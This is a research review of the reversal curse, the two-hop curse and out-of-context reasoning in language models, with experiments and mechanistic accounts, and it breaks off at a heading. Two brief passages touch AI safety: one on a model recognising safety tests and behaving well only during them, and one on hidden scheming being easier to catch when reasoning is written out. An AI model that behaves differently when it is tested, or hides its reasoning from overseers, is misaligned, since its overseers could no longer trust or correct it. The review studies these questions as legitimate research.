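# Do the reversal curse, the two-hop curse and failures of out-of-context reasoning share a cause?

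## What are the reversal curse, the two-hop curse and out-of-context reasoning?

A large language model learns facts while it is trained to predict text, and it stores them in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this parametric knowledge. The reversal curse is that a model often cannot answer a question that asks for a fact in the opposite direction from the one it learned. The two-hop curse is that a model often cannot combine two facts it learned from separate documents unless it writes out the steps. Both belong to the study of out-of-context reasoning (OOCR), in which a model draws or acts on a conclusion from training facts that are absent from its prompt, without writing any reasoning first. Models succeed at OOCR only some of the time.

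### One example for all three

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, taught language models facts about 693 invented trios, each made up of two people and a city. For one trio, the model learns from one document that "Russ's spouse is Hay" and from another that "Hay was born in Showing". The facts are fictional so that no model can have memorised the answers from the web.

To illustrate acting on a fact, we can add a third invented sentence to the training data: "Hay answers every question in German." Once a model has learned all three sentences, we give it these requests with none of the sentences in its prompt.

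| Request | What the model must do with its training facts | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| "Whose spouse is Hay?" | Use "Russ's spouse is Hay" backwards | Russ |
| "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" | Go from Russ to Hay, then from Hay to Showing | Showing |
| "How would Hay reply to: What's the weather like today?" | Recall how Hay answers, and answer that way | A reply in German |

The German case is based on an experiment in *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned models on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. The training data contained no examples of Pangolin's answers in German. They then asked the models in English how Pangolin would answer a question. In a harder version, the prompt named only the company that makes Pangolin, so the model had to work out which chatbot the company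 makes and then which language that chatbot uses.

Each term has a stricter meaning than the table conveys. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, define the reversal failure by probabilities. Train a model on sentences of the form "name is description", then prompt it with the description. The model shows the curse if

P(correct name | description) is no higher than P(random name | description).

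After training on "Russ's spouse is Hay", the model should be no more likely to answer the reverse question with "Russ" than with any other name in the data, which is a stronger claim than that it gets the answer wrong. The second fact also has a reverse question ("Who was born in Showing?"), but with a real city it would have many right answers, so the reversal experiments mostly use descriptions that fit only one person.

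In the two-hop case, Hay is the bridge entity, meaning the answer to the first hop and the subject of the second. A failure counts as the two-hop curse only if the model can answer each hop alone, learned the hops from separate documents, and must answer immediately. A model that never learned Hay's birthplace would fail simply because it lacks that fact. If both facts were in one document, the model could learn a direct link from Russ to Showing and skip Hay. A model allowed to write out its steps, which is called chain of thought (CoT), can write "Hay" first and then use it to answer the second hop. "Curse" is a stronger word than the later evidence supports, since a revised version of the paper reports some success when one of the two facts comes from the model's original training.

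Unlike the two curses, which are failures, OOCR is an ability. *Taken out of context*, by Berglund and colleagues, defines it using a prompt x and a training document d whose connection takes real understanding to see. A model M reasons out of context if d influences its output M(x), assuming that M would not have given the same output without d or another document with the same information. The paper takes the phrase "out-of-context" from earlier work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues.

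### How a model takes in a fact

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows, using the cross-entropy loss:

L = − Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

When a model trains on "Russ's spouse is Hay", the token "Hay" adds about 4.6 to the loss (with natural logarithms) if the model gives it a probability of 0.01, and about 0.1 if the probability is 0.9. Gradient descent changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the total loss. The loss also includes a term for "Russ", but that term depends only on the text before "Russ", so training on this sentence never tests the model on predicting "Russ" from "Hay".

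Experimenters measure failure with the same quantity, the loss. Accuracy shows only whether the model ranked the right answer first, while the loss also shows whether that answer has become more likely. When the loss on the right answers equals the loss on random answers, the model has learned nothing usable about the fact in that direction or combination.

Pretraining applies this procedure to a huge body of text, and fine-tuning continues it on a small, chosen set. Most of the experiments use fine-tuning to insert synthetic (invented) facts, as opposed to the natural facts a model learned in pretraining. Repeating one sentence many times tends to teach the wording more than the fact, so experimenters usually paraphrase. Balesni and colleagues wrote each question and answer in 30 versions, and the reversal experiments also used 30 paraphrases per fact.

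### How a model recalls a fact

Almost all of these models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds one vector per token position, the hidden state. Omitting some details, layer l updates the hidden state at position i by adding two things to it:

hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = hᵢ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + aᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ + mᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

The term a comes from attention, which copies information from the same or earlier positions. The term m comes from a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

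In the usual account of fact recall, a model processes a prompt such as "Hay was born in" in three stages. The early layers gather the subject's name into the hidden state at the name's last token. MLPs, mainly in the middle layers, then look up attributes of the subject and add them to that hidden state. In later layers, attention carries the attribute that fits "born in" to the final position, and the model outputs "Showing".

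Much of the evidence comes from interventions on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran 1,000 factual prompts, scrambled the subject's name with noise, and restored one hidden state at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position, the MLPs mattered far more than attention.

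In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked attention from the final position to other parts of the prompt. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. So the relation reaches the final position before the subject's attributes do. Meng and colleagues place the knowledge in middle-layer MLPs, while Geva and colleagues emphasize lower MLPs and the attention heads, many of which encode links between subjects and attributes in their weights.

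*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still treats a version of this account as canonical, but the account is a simplification. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched two newer 8-billion-parameter models for the smallest set of layers that still produced a given fact. They found no single layer that was sufficient. The layers in a set were often not consecutive, and most facts had at least one alternative set that worked as well. These results are a reason for caution about claims that a model stores a fact in a particular layer.

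The lookup starts from a subject, which bears directly on the curses. Meng and colleagues treat an MLP's weights as a store of keys and values, where the key encodes the subject and the value encodes the attribute. They could rewrite a fact by changing the value attached to one key, but the edit works in only one direction. "The Space Needle is Seattle's iconic landmark" and "Seattle's iconic landmark is the Space Needle" need separate edits. By analogy, a question that starts from Showing gives the model a different key from one that starts from Hay.

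The other feature is that information only moves from earlier layers to later ones. To answer the two-hop question without writing out intermediate steps, a model must work out "Hay" early enough for a later layer to look up where Hay was born. Chain of thought removes this constraint, because the model writes "Hay" as a token and then processes it from the first layer.

### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in the prompt

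The difficulty largely disappears when the relevant facts, such as "Russ's spouse is Hay", are in context, meaning in the prompt when the model answers. Berglund and colleagues note in *The Reversal Curse* that GPT-4 has no trouble reversing a statement that is in context. Balesni and colleagues likewise got correct two-hop answers without CoT when the prompt contained both facts, even among ten unrelated trios. They tentatively suggest that attention can then reach both facts at once, with no lookup in the MLPs.

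Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, make the same distinction using arithmetic. GPT-4 can tell whether the sum of two small numbers in the prompt is even without writing the sum down. But models they trained to give every person's birth month perfectly could not tell whether the month was even-numbered without writing it down first.

So the problem lies in how models store facts in their weights or how they retrieve them, not in a general inability to reason about symmetry, marriage or birthplaces.

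### Where the three ideas came from

Many of the same people worked on all three, at around the same time. *Taken out of context* grew out of a safety concern about situational awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise that it is a model and to tell whether it is being tested or has been deployed. A model with that ability might recall published descriptions of a safety test and behave well only during the test. The team could not study situational awareness directly in the models of 2023, so they studied out-of-context reasoning as a building block of it.

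Two members of the team, Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland, came across the reversal failure during that work. The paper already lists it among its limitations as the "Curse of Reversal", and gives an example in which a model could not name an invented mayor from a description of his office. All seven people who wrote *The Reversal Curse* had worked on the earlier project. Three of them, Balesni, Tomasz Korbak and Owain Evans, named the two-hop curse in 2024.

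Researchers have suspected a common cause since at least then. Balesni and colleagues introduced their experiment by suggesting that the reversal curse might be one symptom of a deeper limit, namely that transformers process, store and retrieve information in a strictly feed-forward way. They then presented two-hop reasoning as another possible symptom.

Other groups found the reversal failure independently, using different methods. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on synthetic biographies, with 100,000 invented people in the main experiments, and asked which person had a given set of attributes. Accuracy was close to zero unless the training text put the attributes before the name. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated how much each training example affects a model's output. Examples with the two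 items in the same order as the test had far more influence than examples with the order reversed. These results make it unlikely that the reversal curse is caused by one team's fine-tuning method, but they don't link it to the two-hop failure. A team looking for inferences that models cannot make from their training data will naturally find several, whether or not they share a cause.

### What would count as a common cause

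The three are linked partly by definition. To answer "Whose spouse is Hay?" from its weights, a model has to draw a conclusion from a training fact that is not in its prompt, which is OOCR in the broad sense. *Taken out of context* uses a stricter definition that requires the connection to be hard to see, so plain reversal is a borderline case there. The two-hop question is OOCR under either definition. Both curses are therefore failures of OOCR in the broad sense, but they could still have different causes, just as cataracts and short sight are both failures of vision with different causes.

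It is still an open question whether these failures share a cause. Researchers can test a proposed common cause by checking whether all the failures follow from one property of the model or its training, whether one remedy fixes them all, and whether the same internal signature appears in all of them.

A proposed common cause must explain when each failure occurs and also allow for the cases where models succeed. Models do sometimes act on facts from training, so the cause can't be that transformers can only repeat stored facts, even though that would predict both curses. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) proposes that the two-hop curse occurs because fine-tuning writes a fact as an answer to give, while the second hop needs it as an entity to read. To be a common cause, this mismatch would also have to produce the reversal curse and the failures to act on a fact.

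Adding "Hay's spouse is Russ" to the training data fixes the reverse question for that couple but reveals little about why the model failed, because it supplies the missing answer. A remedy that leaves the answer out is more informative. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) adds training examples that map each bridge entity to itself, in effect "Hay is Hay", and reports that two-hop composition then works in synthetic settings. If the defect this repairs also caused the reversal curse, we would expect the same remedy to reduce that curse at least somewhat.

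An internal signature is a pattern in the hidden states that appears when the model fails and is missing when it succeeds. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a possible signature of two-hop failure, in which the lower layers build a sound representation of the entity, but the upper layers have mainly learned to turn such representations into outputs and do not reason over them. Finding the same pattern in failed reversals would be good evidence for a shared mechanism. Not finding it would be weaker evidence against one, because Hochman and colleagues report redundancy, which means a model may recall the same fact by more than one route.

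Two of the three failures could share a cause while the third has a different one, or one defect could contribute to all three without fully explaining any of them.

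## How firm is the finding that models cannot reverse what they learn?

When researchers control the order in which a fact appears in training, models almost completely fail to reverse it. Several teams have found this with different methods, though they disagree about what it implies about how models store facts. On real facts, however, recent models show a much smaller gap between forward and reverse recall.

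### Invented celebrities

For *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent people and descriptions, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". Thirty facts always put the name first and thirty always put the description first. Another thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that a model could learn that such facts can be turned round. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 models on 3,600 short documents and then tested each one-order fact with ten prompts that they had kept out of training. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave exactly the right answer this often:

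| Training sentences began with | Question in the trained direction | Question in the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| The name | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| The description | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

The team tested whether training on the name-first facts had made the models even slightly more likely to produce the right name when given the description. They compared the log-probability of the right name with that of a random name from the data. There were twelve training runs, three at each of four model sizes, and no run showed a statistically significant difference. In one run of the largest model, the averages were −10.47 for the right name and −10.28 for a random one. The right name was slightly less likely in eleven of the twelve runs, but all the runs used the same 30 facts, so this may only reflect which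 names GPT-4 happened to invent.

With only thirty facts, the test could have missed a small advantage for the right name. The reported difference and p-value imply that that run alone can't rule out the right name being about four times as likely as a random one. But a log-probability of −10.47 is roughly one chance in 35,000, and even four times that is too low to be useful for answering a question.

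The team tried to get models to reverse facts by varying the learning rate and batch size, switching to a Llama model, and enlarging the dataset to 40,000 documents, but none of these changes worked. They also replaced the facts with instructions. Llama models trained on "Answer [question] with [answer]" later gave the right answer more than 80% of the time. When the instruction put the answer before the question, they were right less than 7% of the time, which the team attributes to chance.

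By contrast, when the prompt contained the invented fact and three worked examples, every GPT-3 model reversed the fact 100% of the time, except that the smallest scored 96.67% in one direction.

Another possible explanation is that models don't understand inverse relations. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a valid reversal often takes more than swapping two names. If Russ's mother is Ann, then Ann's *child* is Russ, and a model that concluded "Ann's mother is Russ" would be over-reversing. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) uses controlled experiments to separate this problem from the effect of the order of the training text. The models did understand the inverse relations, so the paper concludes that text order is the main cause.

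### Models trained from scratch

Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models from scratch, which avoids the objection that facts learned by fine-tuning may be unusually brittle. Each invented biography gave six attributes, such as birth date, university and employer. The models also had ample practice with reverse questions, because they saw them with answers for half of the people. The test used the other half.

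The easiest question gave all six of a person's attributes and asked only for their first name. Accuracy was still near zero, even with the Llama and Mistral designs, with models 5.5 times larger, and with 50 times as many people.

It also stayed there when each person had five biographies with the sentences shuffled and the full name at the start of every sentence. In such a text, a birth date in one sentence comes before the name in the next, but the model can probably copy the name from earlier in the biography without working it out from the date. If that is right, training has to make the model predict the name from the attribute to create a reverse link, and word order alone isn't enough.

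Chain of thought helped only in a special case. GPT-4, as of 2023, could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing the verse's number, subtracting one, and recalling the verse with that number. This works because Bible text on the web has verse numbers both before and after the verses, so each lookup runs forward. "Russ's spouse is Hay" provides no forward steps from Hay back to Russ. Two-hop questions are different, because writing out the steps turns them into two forward questions.

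### Evidence from ordinary pretraining

Invented biographies are unlike the web text that commercial models learn from. In 2023 Grosse and colleagues used influence functions to estimate how much individual training texts affected the outputs of pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. For the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the most influential real training texts consistently mentioned the office before the man.

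The team then wrote test sentences about a fictional country whose first president was Zorald Pfaff. Sentences that put the office before the name strongly influenced whether the model completed the statement with "Zorald Pfaff", even after heavy rewording. Sentences that put the name first had less influence, and deleting the office from them did not change it. Their influence therefore came only from the words "Zorald Pfaff", not from any information about who held the office. This agrees with the likelihood test on the invented celebrities, which used an entirely different method.

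Translation showed the same pattern. The texts that most influenced an English-to-Mandarin translation mostly had the English first, and the team reports that swapping the two languages cut their influence by at least a factor of ten. In the example they print, influence fell less, from 0.116 to 0.030, but a text with only the Mandarin scored 0.020, so the swap removed most of the influence that including the English had added.

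Grosse and colleagues suggest that a model processes words it has read in its lower layers and words it is about to predict in its upper layers, so an update to one set of layers need not affect the other. They also warn that their method, influence functions, approximates what happens close to the final weights, and could miss larger changes in training through which a model might learn to generalise across word order.

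### Is the fact missing, or only hard to recall?

A model that can't name Hay's spouse may have no usable link from Hay to Russ, or it may have one that it can't reach when it has to produce the name itself. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, looked for such a link with multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned openly available chat models on the invented celebrities and offered four options, with the wrong ones drawn from the same set of facts. A familiar-looking name was therefore no clue. Their results for Llama 3 8B are typical:

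| Training sentences began with | Question asks for | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name | The description | 94.4 | 71.8 |
| The name | The name (reverse) | 2.7 | 78.3 |
| The description | The name | 86.1 | 31.4 |
| The description | The description (reverse) | 4.9 | 28.1 |

The open-question scores measure word overlap with the right answer. The multiple-choice scores are percentages correct, and guessing would give 25%.

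The second row seems to weaken the finding that models cannot reverse what they learn. The model almost never produces the right name, yet it picks it from a list 78.3% of the time. Lin and colleagues conclude that models do learn that the name and the description belong together, and that the curse is a weakness in backward recall.

In the third row, after description-first training, the model answers the open question well but does little better than guessing when it sees the options. To find out why, the team asked models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. In 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question, the fact they wrote had a name as its subject. One model had learned, description first, that Uriah Hawthorne composed a symphony called "Abyssal Melodies". Asked to choose the composer, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed it and chose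 him. Names also scored higher than descriptions in the middle and later layers on a measure of which words feed into the answer.

This habit of starting from names suggests an explanation of the second row that needs no backward link. When the options are names, a model that learned name-first facts can recall each name's description in the trained direction and choose the name whose description matches the question. After description-first training the same procedure fails, because the names don't lead to the descriptions. One-way storage together with a habit of starting from names therefore accounts for all four rows. A link that worked equally well from both ends would not explain why models do so badly on description-first facts when the name and the description are both in the prompt.

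I would not take success at multiple choice as proof that the reverse fact is in the weights. It does show that a model can know more than its open-ended answers reveal, and that how it begins its search affects what it finds. This search habit is also hard to change. Training for 20 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 3 left performance on description-first facts near chance, and practice questions about other invented people improved answers only about those people. Lin and colleagues didn't establish where the habit comes from or whether the leading closed models share it.

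Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, give another reason to doubt that models store a single two-way fact. They find that even when a different training objective lets a model overcome the reversal curse, the model appears to store the forward and reverse directions separately.

### Real facts and newer models

Tests that use facts about real people are harder to interpret, because nobody outside the developer knows how often each order appeared in training. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities and got a correct answer 79% of the time. They then took the resulting 1,573 child-parent pairs and asked for a child of each parent. GPT-4 named the celebrity for only 33% of the pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For instance, it correctly named Tom Cruise's mother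 as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but couldn't name her son.

The second question covers only pairs that GPT-4 had got right in the first direction, so the drop on those pairs is from 100% to 33%. Most of the parents are obscure, and GPT-4 may have learned in later training to withhold information about private individuals. Base Llama models, which had no such training, showed the same gap, so caution about privacy can't be the whole explanation.

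Allen-Zhu and Li found a starker gap in 2023. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 produced the next sentence with 65.9% accuracy and the preceding one with 0.8%. This tests recall of a memorised text more than recall of a fact, and I doubt many people who know the novel by heart would do well at producing the preceding sentence.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article's text up to the answer. They then asked about the fact in the article's order and in reverse, without letting the model reason. All but one model did worse in reverse. GPT-5, for example, recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the article's order and 74% in reverse.

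The nine-point gap is much smaller than the near-total failure on invented facts, but it doesn't show that newer models have overcome the reversal curse. Wikipedia facts appear across the web in many wordings, and a model trained on both orders of a fact doesn't need to reverse it. For facts of this kind, the curse now has only a modest practical effect. Showing that the underlying failure has shrunk would require teaching a current model new facts in one order only.

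Calderon and colleagues also found that reverse questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice tests. They take this as evidence that the models hold a two-way association but fail to recall it. The candidate-by-candidate explanation applies here too, and with natural facts, the training text may also have contained the reverse statement.

Their results on reasoning are better evidence for a recall problem. Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5's score by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap from nine points to two. By reasoning, the models built for it recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly, but a much smaller share of the facts they hadn't stored. These are single facts with no steps to work through. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) likewise find in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning helps mostly by aiding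 recall, and that the written reasoning often brings up related facts, which may prime the answer. A model could also propose several names and check each one in the forward direction. Reasoning could help in either of these ways with natural facts, but not with a lone sentence about Hay and Russ.

### People also find it harder to go backwards

One objection is that this difficulty is not peculiar to language models. People recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards, and psychologists have long found that sequences are harder to recall backwards. Some argue that people use different mechanisms for the two directions. Berglund and colleagues raise the comparison themselves, and add that other primates often fail to reverse an order they have learned.

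The researchers reply that the effect is smaller in people, who are slower and less accurate in reverse but usually retain something. Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can normally also say who the first woman in space was. In the controlled tests, a model that has learned a fact in one direction has no measurable advantage in the other, and they know of no human effect that stark.

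I find the reply convincing but limited, because the human studies mostly concern lists and sequences, while the model experiments concern single facts. A person who hears a fact can also hold both halves in mind and reverse it immediately, which is closer to what a model does with a fact in its prompt. Berglund and colleagues did not run their test on people, so nobody knows how well a person would do after reading 30 invented name-first facts and then, some days later, seeing only the descriptions.

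## When can models combine two learned facts without writing out the steps?

Models can sometimes combine two learned facts without writing out the steps, but mostly when they learned the second fact in pretraining or when earlier training already made them use it as a second step. When both facts are new and come from separate documents, models fail about as completely as they do at reversal. The researchers who named this failure the two-hop curse have since withdrawn their broader claim.

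### Two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues split their 693 invented trios into 450 for demonstration and 243 for testing. The models learned both single facts about every trio. For the demonstration trios, they also trained on the two-hop question, sometimes with the steps written out and sometimes with an immediate ("no-CoT") answer. They were then tested on two-hop questions about the other 243 trios. Training had therefore given them both facts needed for each test question, as well as examples of how to answer such questions.

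The team tested Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, with 20 solved examples in each prompt. They rejected any no-CoT answer that mentioned the bridge entity, since writing "Hay" before "Showing" is writing out a step.

The models recalled the single facts perfectly and combined them well when they could write out the steps. Without the steps, their accuracy was no better than chance, and their loss was no lower on the right answers than on answers shuffled between questions. For example, a model could name Hay as Russ's spouse and Showing as Hay's birthplace, but when asked where Russ's spouse was born, it gave "Showing" no more probability than a city from another trio. This failure was as complete as the one in the reversal experiments.

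Llama's no-CoT answers stayed at chance when the team left out the examples with the steps written out, or trained it on the single facts alone. Its CoT answers got worse in both cases.

### Two attempts at a repair

Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the failure might occur because the model stores the second fact in an earlier layer than the first. Balesni and colleagues doubted that this fully explained the failure, because if facts were scattered evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order and accuracy would be around 50%.

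They tested the idea on Llama anyway. They trained the first-hop facts into layers 0–12 with all other layers frozen, then the second-hop facts into layers 12–24, then the two-hop questions with every layer free to change. They went through the three stages twice so that later stages would not erase earlier ones. The model still could not combine the facts.

The team also tried to reward the model for working out the bridge entity. They added a second term to the loss:

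L = L_LM + c · L_aux

L_LM is the ordinary next-token loss, and c sets the weight of L_aux. L_aux applies to a single hidden state in layer 10 of 32, at the last token of the description of the bridge entity, such as "Russ's spouse". In one version, L_aux is low when that state, read as though it were the model's final output, predicts "Hay". In the other, it is low when the state resembles the vector the model uses for "Hay" as an input word.

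Neither version raised two-hop accuracy. L_aux fell to zero on the training questions but stayed high on the test trios. The models had apparently memorised which bridge entity went with which training question, rather than learning to look up a spouse while answering another question.

These two results don't rule out a mismatch between the first lookup's output and what the second lookup responds to. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that L_aux rewards a model for finding Hay but not for using Hay in a second lookup. Confining the birthplace to layers 12–24 ensures that the second lookup comes late enough, but not that it responds to "Hay" in the form the earlier layers supply. The team came to favour this kind of mismatch as the cause.

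### Facts that share a document

Besides combining facts given in the prompt, the models answered correctly without CoT when both facts had appeared next to each other in one training document. This success is harder to interpret because the models may have learned a direct link from Russ to Showing.

Balesni and colleagues tested whether this result held up with other material between the two sentences. Details about Russ's and Hay's heights and their climbing trips didn't hurt performance. Facts about three other trios lowered accuracy, but it stayed above chance. With ten other trios, accuracy fell to chance, but the loss was still lower on the right answers than on random ones, which was not the case in the separate-document experiment.

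In 2025 the team discussed their results in an online post, *Lessons from studying two hop latent reasoning*. A reader objected that a loose association between the names and cities in a document would produce the same pattern. One of the researchers agreed that success when both facts appear in the same document probably doesn't count as true reasoning, and wished the team had compared it with guessing among the entities in the document.

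The reader later repeated the version with three other trios and got about 25% accuracy in one run, against about 5% in the paper, and took this as a sign of real two-hop reasoning. But the document in that version contains four cities, so a model that remembered only those cities and picked one at random would also be right 25% of the time. It would be better to check, as the reader suggested, whether the model gives the right city more often than the wrong ones from the same document.

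### One invented fact and one real one

A different experiment changed the paper's conclusion. It tested whether a model can combine a fact learned in fine-tuning, such as "Russ's spouse is Marie Curie", with one learned in pretraining, such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw". The model had to answer where Russ's spouse was born without writing out the steps.

On questions like this, which combine an invented first fact with a real second one, the models were correct about 20% of the time without CoT. Accuracy varied widely with the kind of bridge entity and answer. Because Russ is invented, no web page can have linked him to Warsaw, and the two facts never appeared in the same document. A model that does clearly better than chance must have connected the two facts through Curie. So although 20% is low, it is strong evidence that models can sometimes combine two learned facts without writing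 out the steps.

The first version of the paper, from November 2024, was titled *The Two-Hop Curse*, and its subtitle presented the failure as a general fact about language models. The paper suggested that current models might be fundamentally limited in their ability to reason without writing out the steps, and compared this limit to the reversal curse. It also argued that the limit would be good for safety, because if models can't reason without writing, people can see their plans by reading their chains of thought, and hidden scheming becomes less likely.

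The 2025 revision, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, keeps the finding about two invented facts but withdraws the general claim. It describes language models as undeniably capable of two-hop reasoning without CoT. In the post, the team warn that either result can mislead, because success on real facts may come from shortcuts, and failure on invented facts may come from an experiment too unlike the way leading models learn. One of them wrote in a reply to comments that they had expected a phenomenon like the reversal curse and may have "over-updated" when they did not get it. The same person called two-hop reasoning without CoT unreliable and did not want readers to think that it simply works.

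The revision weakens the parallel between the two curses, though perhaps less than it appears. Berglund and colleagues ran their controlled reversal tests with invented names. The closest match to the new two-hop result would be a reversal test that teaches a model a new fact about a famous person and then asks for that person's name. A difference between the two curses' results is informative only if the entities are equally familiar in both tests.

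### Real facts in large models

When both facts are real, a model may answer correctly without combining them. Balesni and colleagues gave 19 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Llama and Qwen, questions such as who founded the record label of the band The Centurians. They drew 1,500 questions at random from a collection of 71,569. They counted a question only if the model knew each fact separately and could not answer when the first entity or the first relation was left out. The second condition removes lucky guesses, such as naming a founder famous enough to be a likely answer for any record label.

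Many of the models scored zero without CoT in most question categories. With CoT, nearly all of them had some success in at least half the categories. The team left out reasoning models because it isn't always possible to stop them from reasoning before they answer.

These filters don't catch cases where the band's name and the founder's name appeared on the same page in the model's training data. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test set designed to avoid this problem. One of its examples is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to retrieve the year, 1984, and then the host, but it could skip the year if "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" appeared together often enough in training. The test set therefore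 excludes questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

With those questions gone, models still did well on some types of question and badly on others, and they did much better with CoT. Yang and colleagues didn't test chains longer than two hops because two-hop performance was already quite low. Their two-hop results fit the 20% average for mixed facts. Both findings count against a fixed inability to combine facts and suggest that the ability depends heavily on which facts are involved.

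The newest models in these tests date from the first half of 2025, so we don't know how well the leading models of late 2026 combine facts without writing out the steps. If a newer model scored higher on real facts, the reason may be that its training data included more pages stating the combined fact outright. Teaching a current model an invented first fact, as Balesni and colleagues did, would avoid that problem.

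### Composition after very long training

Experiments with small models help explain why the facts matter so much, because the researchers control all the training data. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on a random network of facts. In the main setting, the network had 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, and the training data included all 40,000 single facts.

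The team set aside 5% of the facts, which appeared in training only as single facts. They combined the other 95% into two-hop examples and trained the model on a random selection of these, about 7.2 for every single fact. They then tested it on new combinations of facts that had already appeared in other two-hop examples, and on combinations of the facts they had set aside.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model got more than 99% of its training examples right, but at most 9.2% of new combinations of the practised facts. After roughly 50 times as many steps, its accuracy on these combinations was almost perfect. Researchers use the term grokking for this pattern, in which a model generalises long after it has memorised its training data. On the facts set apart, accuracy stayed at zero even after two million steps.

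To see what had changed, Wang and colleagues replaced individual hidden states and checked whether the answer changed. In the trained model, the layers up to layer 5 look up the bridge entity, and the layers above look up the second fact. The bridge entity was already present in layer 5 before grokking, but it had little effect on the answer. The model was probably recalling each training question and its answer as a single fact. During grokking, the second lookup developed in the upper layers.

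The team explain the change by counting how many items each solution has to store. Let N be the number of single facts and φ the number of two-hop examples per single fact. A model that memorises everything stores

N_mem = N + φN

items. A model that composes stores every fact in its lower layers, plus another copy in its upper layers of each fact that serves as a second hop, so

N_gen ≤ 2N.

With φ = 7.2, memorising requires storing 8.2N items, while composing requires at most 2N. Training also uses weight decay, which constantly pushes the weights to be smaller and, in the long run, favours the solution that stores fewer items.

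Several of their other results fit this explanation. Composition appeared sooner when φ was larger, and with φ = 18 the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting its training data. Enlarging the dataset by adding entities at the same φ did not help, so the gain came from having more examples per fact. More weight decay also made composition appear sooner.

It also explains why the model fails on the facts set apart. Training never rewards the model for keeping an upper-layer copy of a fact that never serves as a second hop. In the failed cases, the team found the right bridge entity in layer 5, so the first lookup had worked. The second lookup failed because the upper layers had no copy of the fact it needed.

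### When both lookups can run at once

Wang and colleagues found an exception when they trained the same kind of model to compare two entities, for example to say which of two people is younger. This task also requires recalling two facts from the weights, and the model again learned it only through grokking. But this time it succeeded on facts that hadn't appeared in any comparison during training.

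The difference is that a comparison question names both people, so the model can look up both ages at the same time in its lower layers and compare them in higher layers. One copy of each fact is enough for this. A two-hop question names only Russ, so the model has to find Hay before it can look up Hay's birthplace.

So transformers can combine facts from their weights, including facts they have never combined before, as long as the question names the subject of each one. The two-hop difficulty is therefore narrower than a general weakness at combining facts. It may be linked to the reversal curse, since "Whose spouse is Hay?" also doesn't name the subject from which the model learned the fact.

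If composition fails because upper layers lack a copy of the fact, letting layers share weights should help. Wang and colleagues report that a shared-weight design improves composition of held-out facts. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), however, tests whether grokked models with shared weights can apply this skill to new facts, and reports that they may not generalise as expected. It also finds that grokking and the two-stage circuit can each occur without the other. On familiar facts, models that had not grokked already followed the same reasoning path as those that had, which casts some doubt on the idea that models only memorise until late in training. The two studies used different architectures, so both could be right about their own models.

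### Storing each fact twice

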